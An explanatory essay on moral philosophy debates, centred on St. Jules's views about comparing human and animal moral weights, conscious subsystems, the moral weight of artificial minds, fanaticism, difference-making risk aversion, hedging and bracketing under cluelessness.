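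There is more than one human unit for comparison. Suppose a certain human pain matters either half as much or twice as much as a certain belief-like preference, with a 50% chance of each. If you fix the value of the pain, the preference is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 times as much on average. If you fix the value of the preference, the pain is worth 1.25 times as much on average, so each comes out more important than the other depending on which one you fix. The same can happen with two pains. St. Jules is unsure how the pains he has had compare, and doubts there is a precise answer.

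His solution is to repeat the calculation for each reference point. You work out the expected weights of humans and chickens relative to a particular pain, then a particular preference, and so on. Where you can estimate the exchange rate between two reference points, you can add the results. Otherwise he would combine them with a method that needs no common unit, such as an imagined parliament of moral views.

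The separate calculations may still all imply that chickens matter a good deal. Suppose that, for any strength of reason to help a human, the probability of a reason at least 1/100 as strong to help a chicken is at least half as high. Then the chicken's expected weight is at least 0.5 × 1/100, or 0.5% of the human's. St. Jules finds something like this plausible for most reference points. He would go higher for pain because he gives at least a 5% chance that a burn or broken bone hurts a chicken about as intensely as a similar injury hurts a person. That chance alone brings the expected weight of the chicken's pain to 5%. If a pain's intensity depends on how much of an individual's own attention it takes up, humans have no advantage in intensity over chickens.

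Reasons other than welfare could apply to chickens too. The philosophers Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard argue that animals have rights or that we have duties to them, and farmers are responsible for their chickens' existence, much as parents are for their children's. This part of the argument is shakier. Kant held that we have duties only to rational beings, which may be a moral claim rather than a factual one. If so, Kant's reasons and Korsgaard's may not be measurable in the same unit, a question St. Jules leaves open.

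### Whether the uncertainty is factual or moral

Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that the problem can't be resolved when the uncertainty is moral. In his example, you can press one button to spare a human from pain or another to spare two elephants. Tomasik assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is then half as good as helping the human if weight follows neuron count, and twice as good if every animal counts equally. If you give each view a 50% chance, then whichever button you plan to press, the other looks 1.25 times as good.

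Tomasik agrees that this is easy to solve if the uncertainty is about facts. If you know exactly which brain activity you value but not how much of it elephants have, you have one scale and can take the average. But two moral views have separate scales, and you can multiply every value in one of them by 1,000 without changing which option is best under that view. With the human fixed at 1 in both views, the elephants outweigh the human by 1.25 to 1. If you multiply the values in the neuron-count view by 1,000, the human outweighs the elephants by 500.5 to 251. Nothing in either view determines the right multiplier. Tomasik would instead let the two views bargain in a moral parliament.

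St. Jules accepts most of this. He and Tomasik disagree about how much of the uncertainty about animals is factual. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024) argues that the uncertainty in Rethink Priorities' estimates of moral weight is factual. Those estimates assume hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and set a human at 1 and nonexistence at 0. The researchers used brain size, aversive behaviour and similar features as evidence of how much an animal feels, without treating them as valuable in themselves. How much a migraine hurts doesn't depend on which feature is the best evidence. Shiller admits that one set of features had an explicitly moral rationale, but says that removing it wouldn't significantly change the results.

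Fixing a human unit doesn't always favour animals. A commenter asked Shiller about a case with a 50% chance that hedonism is true. If it is true, animal charities do 500 units of good and global health charities do 1. If it is false, animal charities do 1 and global health charities do 1,000. Shiller suggested treating the non-hedonist view as one that gives pain the same weight as hedonism does but also values personal flourishing, which animals are assumed to lack. Animal charities then score 500 on both views, and global health charities narrowly beat them with an average of 500.5.

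The factual reading works only if there is a fact about how much a chicken suffers. Shiller says that Tomasik and the researcher Carl Shulman think the physical facts don't settle which states count as suffering, so deciding is partly a moral matter. St. Jules can't easily dismiss this view, because he is an illusionist and suspects there may be no fact about which creatures have experiences.

In a follow-up in February 2024, he moved some way towards Tomasik. Suppose you give 80% credence to a loose standard of consciousness, which chickens meet as fully as humans do, and 20% to a strict standard, which chickens fail. A chicken's weight relative to a human's then depends on how much more it matters to meet the strict standard, so it need not be 80%. It is close to zero if meeting the strict standard matters a million times more, and close to 100% if meeting it matters very little. St. Jules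 doubts that any particular choice of these relative values can be justified, and prefers methods that don't require one. So fixing the human unit deals with the doubts that better science could settle, but Tomasik's objection stands if the doubt is about what to count as suffering.

### The alien with its own unit

An intelligent alien could follow St. Jules's reasoning and use its own kind as the unit of moral weight. The Forum user titotal imagined a human and an alien who meet in space. Each has a friend adrift, and there is time to save only one. The human assumes that moral weight is proportional to neuron count, and gives a 50% chance that the alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. The alien's expected weight is then 3.025 humans, so the human tries to save the alien's friend, even if the human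 friend is somewhat closer. The alien makes the same calculation in its own unit and tries to save the human. titotal concludes from this symmetry that the reasoning is wrong, and probably wrong for elephants and chickens too.

St. Jules accepts that the human and the alien would disagree, and doesn't see this as a problem. Neither has felt the other's suffering, so they have different evidence and value slightly different things, much like a hedonist and someone who thinks satisfied preferences are what matter. They could make a deal to avoid working against each other. This reply is reasonable when each side values a feeling that the other has never had. It fits titotal's example less well, because both sides there value the same thing, neurons, and could in principle count them.

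Lukas Finnveden turned the objection into a money pump. Someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain doesn't know whether an alien matters half as much as a human, equally, or twice as much. They are indifferent between helping the two, so they accept a penny to help the human. Then they have some experiences, start using the human's value as a fixed unit, and pay two pennies to switch to the alien, so they lose a penny whatever the experiences were like.

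St. Jules answered that nobody is in this position, because people feel things long before they theorize about welfare, so they use human units from the start. Shiller replied that the person must have had some prior expectation of how strong human and alien experiences would be. If the person's own experiences turn out stronger than expected, that may be a reason to favour the human. But Finnveden pointed out that people who weigh animals against humans never ask whether pain is worse than they would have guessed before feeling any, and suspected that this is because the question makes no sense.

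If Finnveden is right, there is no neutral scale that humans and aliens could agree on. St. Jules can accept that, since he claims only that humans should reason from human experience. But the problem also arises between humans. A commenter noted that if people vary in how intensely they experience things, and each uses their own experience as the unit, each will conclude that other people matter more on average. St. Jules basically agreed, and said he would still need several reference points.

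### Many subjects in one brain

A large brain might also matter more because it contains more than one subject. Fischer and colleagues, including St. Jules, examined the hypothesis that brains have conscious subsystems whose experiences are inaccessible to the subject that gives verbal reports. The argument's premises are that some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and that being part of a larger conscious system doesn't stop them from being conscious.

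The second premise draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China act as the neurons of one brain, communicating by radio. Even if the whole system is conscious, the people in it would still be conscious. On the first premise, St. Jules had argued in 2020 that several leading theories of consciousness would count many small neural systems as conscious if their proponents dropped some restrictions that seem arbitrary. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many subsystems, but a part of the brain can also broadcast to its own parts.

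A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If the number of subsystems is proportional to the number of neurons, a human has roughly 400 times as many subsystems as a chicken. If all of them hurt when the whole brain does, there is about 400 times as much pain in the human brain as in the chicken's.

The authors still advise against acting on the hypothesis. They cite estimates that, if chicken and human welfare count equally, corporate campaigns for chickens do 5,000 to 45,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Even if the lowest estimate is ten times too high, the corrected figure of 500 is still more than 400. Theories that imply small clusters of neurons are conscious also tend to imply that mites and ants are conscious, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants.

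They also think the hypothesis is very unlikely. Much of the evidence for theories of consciousness comes from features of people's brains when they report an experience, which doesn't show that everything with those features is conscious. A piece of human brain the size of a fruit fly's brain almost certainly doesn't do what a fly's brain does, because it evolved to serve a larger system. The extra neurons in a larger brain may just allow finer distinctions. Someone could also invent an opposite theory, on which small brains feel more because they can't dampen their feelings. The authors suggest staying roughly neutral between types of brain, or at least strictly limiting the resources spent on the hypothesis.

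St. Jules later gave neuron counts a larger role. In a discussion that began in November 2025 under Bob Fischer's post *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird*, he wrote that anyone who gives weight to nematodes, tiny worms with about 302 neurons, should also consider conscious subsystems. Under probabilities he finds plausible, this makes expected moral weights roughly proportional to neuron count. He cited the illustration in "the conscious subsystems post", the Forum version of the paper with Fischer and Shriver.

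That paper gives a 20% probability to each premise and 20% to the claim that 10,000 neurons are enough for a conscious subsystem. The first row below shows its result, and the other two show the results of the same arithmetic with lower probabilities.

| Probability of each claim | Expected subjects per human | Expected subjects per chicken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68,801 | 177 | 389 |
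| 5% | 1,076 | 3.75 | 287 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 1.02 | 9 |

At 20% each, the chance that all three claims are true is only 0.8%, but a human brain has room for 8.6 million such subsystems, so they dominate the average. St. Jules can therefore think the hypothesis is improbable and still get weights close to proportional. The result is fragile, because the ratio falls to about 9 at 1% each, St. Jules gives no figures in the comment for the probabilities he now finds plausible, and the paper's authors call their own probabilities "very low".

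A ratio of 389 would make a chicken worth about 0.26% of a human, roughly half of Karnofsky's 0.5%. A commenter estimated that even with weights proportional to neurons, the total welfare of soil nematodes, whether good or bad, is 47.6 times that of humans. In reply, St. Jules agreed that nematodes could still matter a lot.

He does reject more extreme ways of counting. Your brain minus one neuron would still be conscious, but he thinks treating it as a second subject is double counting. If every overlapping subset of neurons counted as a subject, the number of subjects could grow exponentially with brain size, and one whale might outweigh all living humans.

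### Artificial minds

St. Jules wouldn't use an artificial system as the unit, for the same reasons that he wouldn't use a chicken. He would ask how far an AI does whatever humans do when they suffer, want things or judge things to be good or bad. The answer may be a matter of degree. One theory holds that consciousness requires a model of one's own attention, and even the Windows Task Manager, which displays what a computer is working on, might count as a very crude model of this kind.

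Even with a fixed unit, we still have to estimate the probabilities, which is harder for AI than for chickens. Shiller would not straightforwardly extend Rethink Priorities' method to non-biological systems. When a chicken behaves as we do, the anatomy and ancestry it shares with us give some reason to think that similar feelings are responsible, but an AI shares neither with us.

With so little evidence, a small chance that a being has enormous moral weight can dominate the comparison. A commenter on *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* worried that the method could lead people to chase the possibility of artificial minds with vastly greater capacities for experience. Fischer and colleagues add that digital minds might have conscious subsystems too, potentially more of them than humans have. St. Jules agreed with the commenter that the method is very vulnerable to this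 problem, but he blamed the practice of maximizing expected value and would give more weight to views that limit risky bets. He wants those views to be consistent, so if a 1% chance that chickens matter as much as humans is too small to act on, a 1% chance that a project to help humans will succeed is also too small.

An AI could also do the weighing. St. Jules says that an AI might actually be in the position of Finnveden's amnesiac, with no experience of its own to use as a unit. He suggests that it use a moral parliament or some other method that doesn't need a common scale.

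An artificial mind could weigh more than a human even by human standards, if it suffered more intensely, contained more subjects or lived longer. It is less clear whether capacities that humans lack would add anything. St. Jules imagines aliens or AI systems with their own kind of suffering, "a-suffering", who find it unclear whether humans a-suffer at all. He gives two reasons not to give a-suffering extra weight. We define suffering by reference to humans, so adding neurons or functions to your brain wouldn't make it any truer that you suffer. And a being that could feel both kinds might compare them directly and conclude that humans lack nothing important. He finds that reasonably likely, but gives at least a 1% chance that there are important standards that other beings can meet and humans can't, and says that 1% could be too low. Using human experience as the unit doesn't help much in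 deciding how much such a standard would matter, since no human has felt what it measures.

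## How to act when consequences are deeply uncertain

Improbable events can dominate a comparison of expected values, just as improbable moral weights can. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives. The two options have equal expected value, but if the gamble could save two million lives, it would have twice the expected value of the sure option. However small the probability, a large enough payoff gives the gamble the higher expected value. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure good, a tiny chance of some large enough payoff is better.

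### Fanaticism and unbounded payoffs

In 2023 St. Jules argued that maximizing expected total welfare is probably irrational by its defenders' own standards. If total welfare has no upper limit, there can be gambles like the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. But every payoff is finite, so whatever you win is worth less than the game's expected value.

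St. Jules adapts a money pump from the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. Your future, A, is a gamble of this kind, and a genie will tell you how it turns out unless you pay $50 to make the genie go away. If you listen, you'll hear some finite number. The genie will then offer, for $100, to swap your outcome for a fresh gamble, B, with the same odds that A had. An infinite expectation beats any finite number, so you'll accept the swap whatever number you hear. Listening therefore leaves you with B minus $100, which is worse than A minus $50, so you pay the $50 to avoid hearing true information that is free.

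A bounded utility function, one with a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, avoids this. But adopting one creates problems for utilitarians. Russell proved that, with unbounded payoffs, three attractive principles conflict. Stochastic dominance requires preferring one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter who has the welfare. Separability means that which option is better doesn't depend on people you can't affect. Impartiality and separability are among the main premises of arguments for utilitarianism, so giving up either to keep stochastic dominance weakens the case for utilitarianism. St. Jules grants that the result hurts other theories too, but he thinks it hurts utilitarianism more.

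The main reply from defenders of expected value is that these paradoxes require gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, and infinity causes problems throughout decision theory. With finitely many outcomes, the principles are consistent and support expected value. St. Jules answers that bounded utility functions work well even with infinitely many outcomes, and that no one can be certain of a limit on how long an action's effects will last, since there is always some chance that they will last one second longer.

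Defenders of expected value can also say that the genie is too far-fetched to matter. St. Jules has some sympathy with this, and doesn't think rationality requires avoiding every hypothetical money pump. "I'd rather hypothetically lose than definitely lose," he writes. But anyone who dismisses far-fetched objections to expected value has to dismiss them for its rivals too, and then the money pump arguments no longer show that expected value is the only rational rule.

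In *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* (2022), he had considered a different defence, that you might commit in advance to keeping the best gamble, much as a stranded hitchhiker would want to commit to paying a driver who rescues only people who will pay. St. Jules thought this might work but found bounded functions cleaner. A commenter objected that the standard axioms require preferences even over physically impossible choices. St. Jules withdrew his description of the axioms as "fairly weak", but replied that "physically impossible" usually means very improbable, because we could be wrong about physics.

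Even if you reject maximizing expected value as a rule, you may still have to take some of the risks it requires. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes only stochastic dominance, which requires you to choose an act if it gives better odds of reaching every possible total of value. A risky act can meet this condition if you're uncertain enough about how much value exists elsewhere in the universe. A drawback is that whether to take a risk in a life-or-death situation can depend on how many sentient beings you think live in galaxies you'll never affect, which Tarsney thinks is odd but intelligible.

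### Caution about making a difference

Many people dislike long shots because they worry that their own donation will achieve nothing or do harm, not because they are thinking about the total value of the universe. Difference-making risk aversion is caution about the difference your act makes compared with a default, usually doing nothing, whereas ordinary risk aversion is caution about how the world turns out, whoever is responsible.

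St. Jules is very sympathetic to difference-making caution, but in *Better difference-making views* (2024) he argues against its standard form. Almost any act might cause or prevent a tornado somewhere through a butterfly effect. Suppose the world is worth 1 without the tornado and 0 with it, and acting only changes the circumstances in which it strikes. The last row adds a small, certain benefit to acting.

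| Option | State a (50%) | State b (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Act, with a sure benefit of 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The first two options offer the same odds, so someone who cares only about how the world turns out is indifferent between them. Compared with doing nothing, acting makes a difference of +1 in state a and −1 in state b. If losses count double, the average difference is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from doing nothing. If acting also brings the sure benefit of 0.1, the differences are +1.1 and −0.9, and the average is (1.1 − 1.8)/2 = −0.35. Doing nothing still ranks higher, even though it gives even odds of 1 or 0 and acting gives even odds of 1.1 or 0.1.

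The standard objection is that this isn't benevolence. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that a benevolent person fundamentally wants the world to be better, and that wanting to make a difference can conflict with this. St. Jules agrees, and adds that the default is hard to justify if only consequences matter. He also points out that, strangely, caution about your own impact can be a reason not to make others more cautious. If a funder's work has huge possible benefits and huge possible harms, persuading it to do something safer could lose the benefits, and you would be creating the risk of that loss.

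One of his repairs is to sort the outcomes before comparing them, so that the worst case of acting lines up with the worst case of doing nothing. In the example, 0.1 is then compared with 0 and 1.1 with 1, so acting is better by 0.1 either way. But this makes choices sensitive to the welfare of beings nobody affects, as Tarsney's approach does, and it means giving up the idea that what matters is the difference you make in each particular state.

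Another repair to the standard view is to discount large gains and large losses equally. The chance of causing a tornado then cancels the chance of preventing one, so the choice depends on the sure benefit. This seems the most promising repair, because it still discounts long shots but doesn't favour doing nothing.

St. Jules also considers letting each option serve as the default in turn, which can favour long shots. In the choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, the certain option has a tiny chance of falling 999,999 lives short of the gamble. If larger shortfalls count more than proportionally, that chance weighs heavily against the certain option. St. Jules guesses, without a proof, that the gamble wins however the caution works, but if losses simply count double, as in the tornado example, the two options tie.

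### Hedging with a portfolio

Someone worried about causing harm can also try to offset it. In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (2020), St. Jules imagines a donor who has a range of plausible expected values for each intervention but can't settle on a single estimate. Saving human lives might increase meat consumption, for example, and nobody is sure how either affects wild animals. His invented figures show the effects of each unit of spending, and the last row shows the total for a budget of ten units.

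| Spending | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health, 1 unit | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed animals, 1 unit | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Wild animals, 1 unit | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Portfolio of 1, 4 and 5 units | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each intervention might harm some group on balance, but the portfolio is good for all three groups even in the worst case. In the worst case for farmed animals, the global health work contributes −300, the farmed animal work 400 and the wild animal work −50, for a total of 50. Doing nothing scores zero for every group, so St. Jules thinks the donor is not permitted to do nothing. He also prefers portfolios that beat doing nothing on every plausible view, but calls this more a personal preference than a requirement.

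In June 2025 Nicolas Macé, one of the researchers who developed bracketing, pointed out a gap in the case for hedging. If the three columns use a common unit and can be added up, a portfolio that is safe in every column must contain at least one intervention that is safe overall. In this example, that intervention is the wild animal work, whose worst total is 100 − 10 − 10 = 80 per unit. Ten units of it guarantee at least 800, while the portfolio's worst case is 110. A donor who can add the columns therefore doesn't need to hedge. If the donor is clueless about every intervention's total, no portfolio of those interventions is safe in every column.

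St. Jules conceded the point for his example, but replied that it may not be possible to add the columns if you're morally uncertain about the weights of different species. He also argued that, even if you can add them, two interventions with uncertain totals can be safe together when one does well exactly where the other does badly. In April 2026 he wrote that adding might fail even for someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, because he uses multiple reference points for moral weights. These replies show how hedging could work in principle, but the second requires knowing how the errors in two estimates are related, and somebody who is clueless about both is unlikely to know that. Hedging also fails if one intervention breaks a rule that no benefit can outweigh, because any portfolio containing that intervention breaks the rule too.

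### Cluelessness and bracketing

The argument for cluelessness is roughly that an action's far-future effects could outweigh its near-term ones, and that we understand those far-future effects too poorly to justify one set of probabilities over another. If we keep every reasonable set, we can prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Almost no action meets that test. Even kicking a puppy might provoke a bystander into working harder on AI safety, which could raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

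*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) looks for a principled way to set such effects aside. In bottom-up bracketing, you ask for each individual whether an option is better for them in expectation. You leave out everyone for whom the answer is indeterminate and add up the effects on the rest. If you donate malaria nets, you know that this is good for the children they protect. If you're clueless about the effects on everyone else, you count only the effects on the children, so donating is better.

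Bottom-up bracketing can override things you know. Suppose an act takes 1 from Ann, and gives 10 to either Ben or Carl while taking 5 from the other, and you have no idea which. Ben and Carl together gain 5, so the total certainly rises by 4. But it is indeterminate whether the act is better for Ben, and likewise for Carl, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out. Only Ann's loss remains, and the act counts as worse than not acting. Top-down bracketing avoids this because it uses the largest groups about whose total you aren't clueless.

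In August 2026 the Forum held a competition for critiques of the cluelessness argument, which drew 76 essays. A pseudonymous user, Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defended the bottom-up version, on the ground that altruistic reasons come from individuals and not from totals. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that this essay shared second place, and that St. Jules won a prize for comments that deepened the discussion of bracketing. (He was by then on the staff of Macroscopic and couldn't take the money.)

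St. Jules expected that bottom-up bracketing would rarely guide action as it stands. Huge numbers of possible people would exist only if you donate, as would huge numbers of others only if you don't. If each of those with a good life counts as gaining from existence, you know which option is better for each of them, so you can't leave them out. But you don't know which group's interests outweigh the other's, so you are again clueless about which option is better overall.

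He solves this by matching people across outcomes. Alice, who exists only if you donate, is paired with someone who exists only if you don't. You usually can't tell which of them would be better off, so both are left out of the comparison, and the choice depends on the effects on the children with malaria after all.

He bases the matching on common causes. He suggests that Alice is the same person in two outcomes largely because her psychology has the same causes in both, including the DNA that built her adult brain. Two humans inherited their DNA from more recent shared ancestors than a human and a chicken did, so it makes sense to match humans with humans. Likewise, someone choosing between two dog breeders is a common cause of whichever puppy they get, so the possible puppies match.

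Clifton, one of the competition's judges, thought counterparts were in tension with a person-centred view. *Impartial Partially* agreed and called inventing a counterpart for Alice a nonstarter. The theory was meant to establish what is better for Alice, and her counterpart is somebody else. St. Jules can answer that identity across outcomes is a matter of degree, so a counterpart is only further along the same scale. That helps if you accept his account of identity, but even a close counterpart is still not Alice.

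St. Jules himself found another difficulty. If you match people against the average person in the other outcome, removing each pair changes the average, so the verdict might depend on which person you start with. Andreas Mogensen, another judge, showed that bracketing has trouble with identity even without counterparts. In one of the essay's cases, he used the name "Twiggy" for whoever would have welfare of 20 under one option. The other option is then guaranteed to be worse for Twiggy, although it isn't guaranteed to be worse for any ordinary person in the case.

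Grouping effects raises a similar problem. A commenter imagined an act that gets you a tasty snack, leaves buried glass that will probably injure someone in 100 years, and changes the long-term future in ways you can't assess. Bracketing seems to recommend the act, because the victim might also gain from the unknown effects, and the commenter felt this was wrong. St. Jules replied that lumping all the unknown effects together biases the result. You could separate each path that makes a lasting dictatorship more likely from each path that makes it less likely, but then you need a reason to ignore some combinations and not others. The commenter accepted that this problem is unsolved in general, but still felt that bracketing gave the wrong answer about the glass.

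Impartial Partially also suggested that indeterminacy may sometimes be the right answer. St. Jules agreed, but said that if a theory practically never guides action, he'd move on to others that could. This uses moral uncertainty as a way out of cluelessness. Under DiGiovanni's proposal of metanormative bracketing, you set aside the moral views that give no verdict and follow the ones that do, so you can still rule out kicking the puppy on grounds of conscience. Averaging across moral views wouldn't achieve this, because a view that gives no verdict makes the average indeterminate too if it has enough weight.

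### Choosing at random

The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, instead considers a case where you have no idea how likely some proposition X is. You can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 if X is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet is better than saving one for certain at every probability of X. But if you flip a fair coin to choose between the bets, you save 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so the coin flip is better than saving one for certain. Thornley concludes that you shouldn't choose an option unless it is best at some reasonable probability, and that you may choose any option that is uniquely best at one.

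St. Jules asked how to choose when several options pass, and whether you could pick among them at random. He then found a counterexample to this by raising the sure option to 60.

| Option | X is 10% likely | X is 50% likely | X is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for certain | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 if X | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 100 if not X | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Coin flip between the bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

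Each of the first three options is uniquely best in one column, so each is permissible. The coin flip between the two bets is worth 50 at every probability, so it is always worse than the sure 60. You may therefore choose either bet, but you shouldn't flip a coin to choose between them. This means you can't treat the permissible options as interchangeable, though it doesn't refute Thornley's rule, which never recommends a mixture. Thornley's answer was to check for moral reasons other than consequences and then choose freely. In practice, he would use the probabilities he'd give if forced to name a number.

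St. Jules also worried that doing nothing might almost always pass the test. Clifton, whom Aldred and Tremlett quote, doubts that passing means much. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab could be the single best option on one reasonable set of probabilities and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

### Near-term animal welfare and long-term AI work

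St. Jules doesn't draw a single ranking of causes from these arguments. In 2020 he thought hedging would shift some effort from global health and extinction risk towards animals and s-risks. Preventing extinction could allow factory farming to continue and people to spread animal suffering to other planets. But some extinction threats, including AI, could also lead to outcomes far worse than extinction.

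Caution about making a difference can support opposite priorities. St. Jules thinks that discounting large gains and losses equally makes near-term work and helping animals that are more likely to be sentient more attractive. Treating each option as the default could favour long-term work and helping invertebrates even more than expected value does.

Near-term animal work can also backfire. St. Jules tentatively thinks that persuading people to eat less meat increases wild animal populations, which he considers bad because he is suffering-focused. AI work can backfire too. In *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on backfire risks in AI safety, Holden Karnofsky worries about both AI and the wrong humans taking over the world, and says that reducing one danger can increase the other.

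Impartial Partially suggested one way to prioritize the near term. If a tiny enough chance of terrible suffering counts only as a minor harm, the far future matters less, because our actions barely change the prospects of any particular future person. St. Jules objected that this would also dismiss farmed chickens. Animal campaigns take years to have an effect, so they help chickens that haven't been bred yet, and any particular possible chicken is extremely unlikely to hatch. Causing millions more chickens to live on factory farms would then count as only a minor harm to each possible chicken.

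Impartial Partially found this troubling and proposed describing the victims as whichever chickens will actually suffer, rather than as particular birds with particular DNA. Under that description, their suffering is close to certain. Far-future victims can be described the same way, but whether they count for as much depends on how likely they are to exist, which is one of the things we're supposed to be clueless about.
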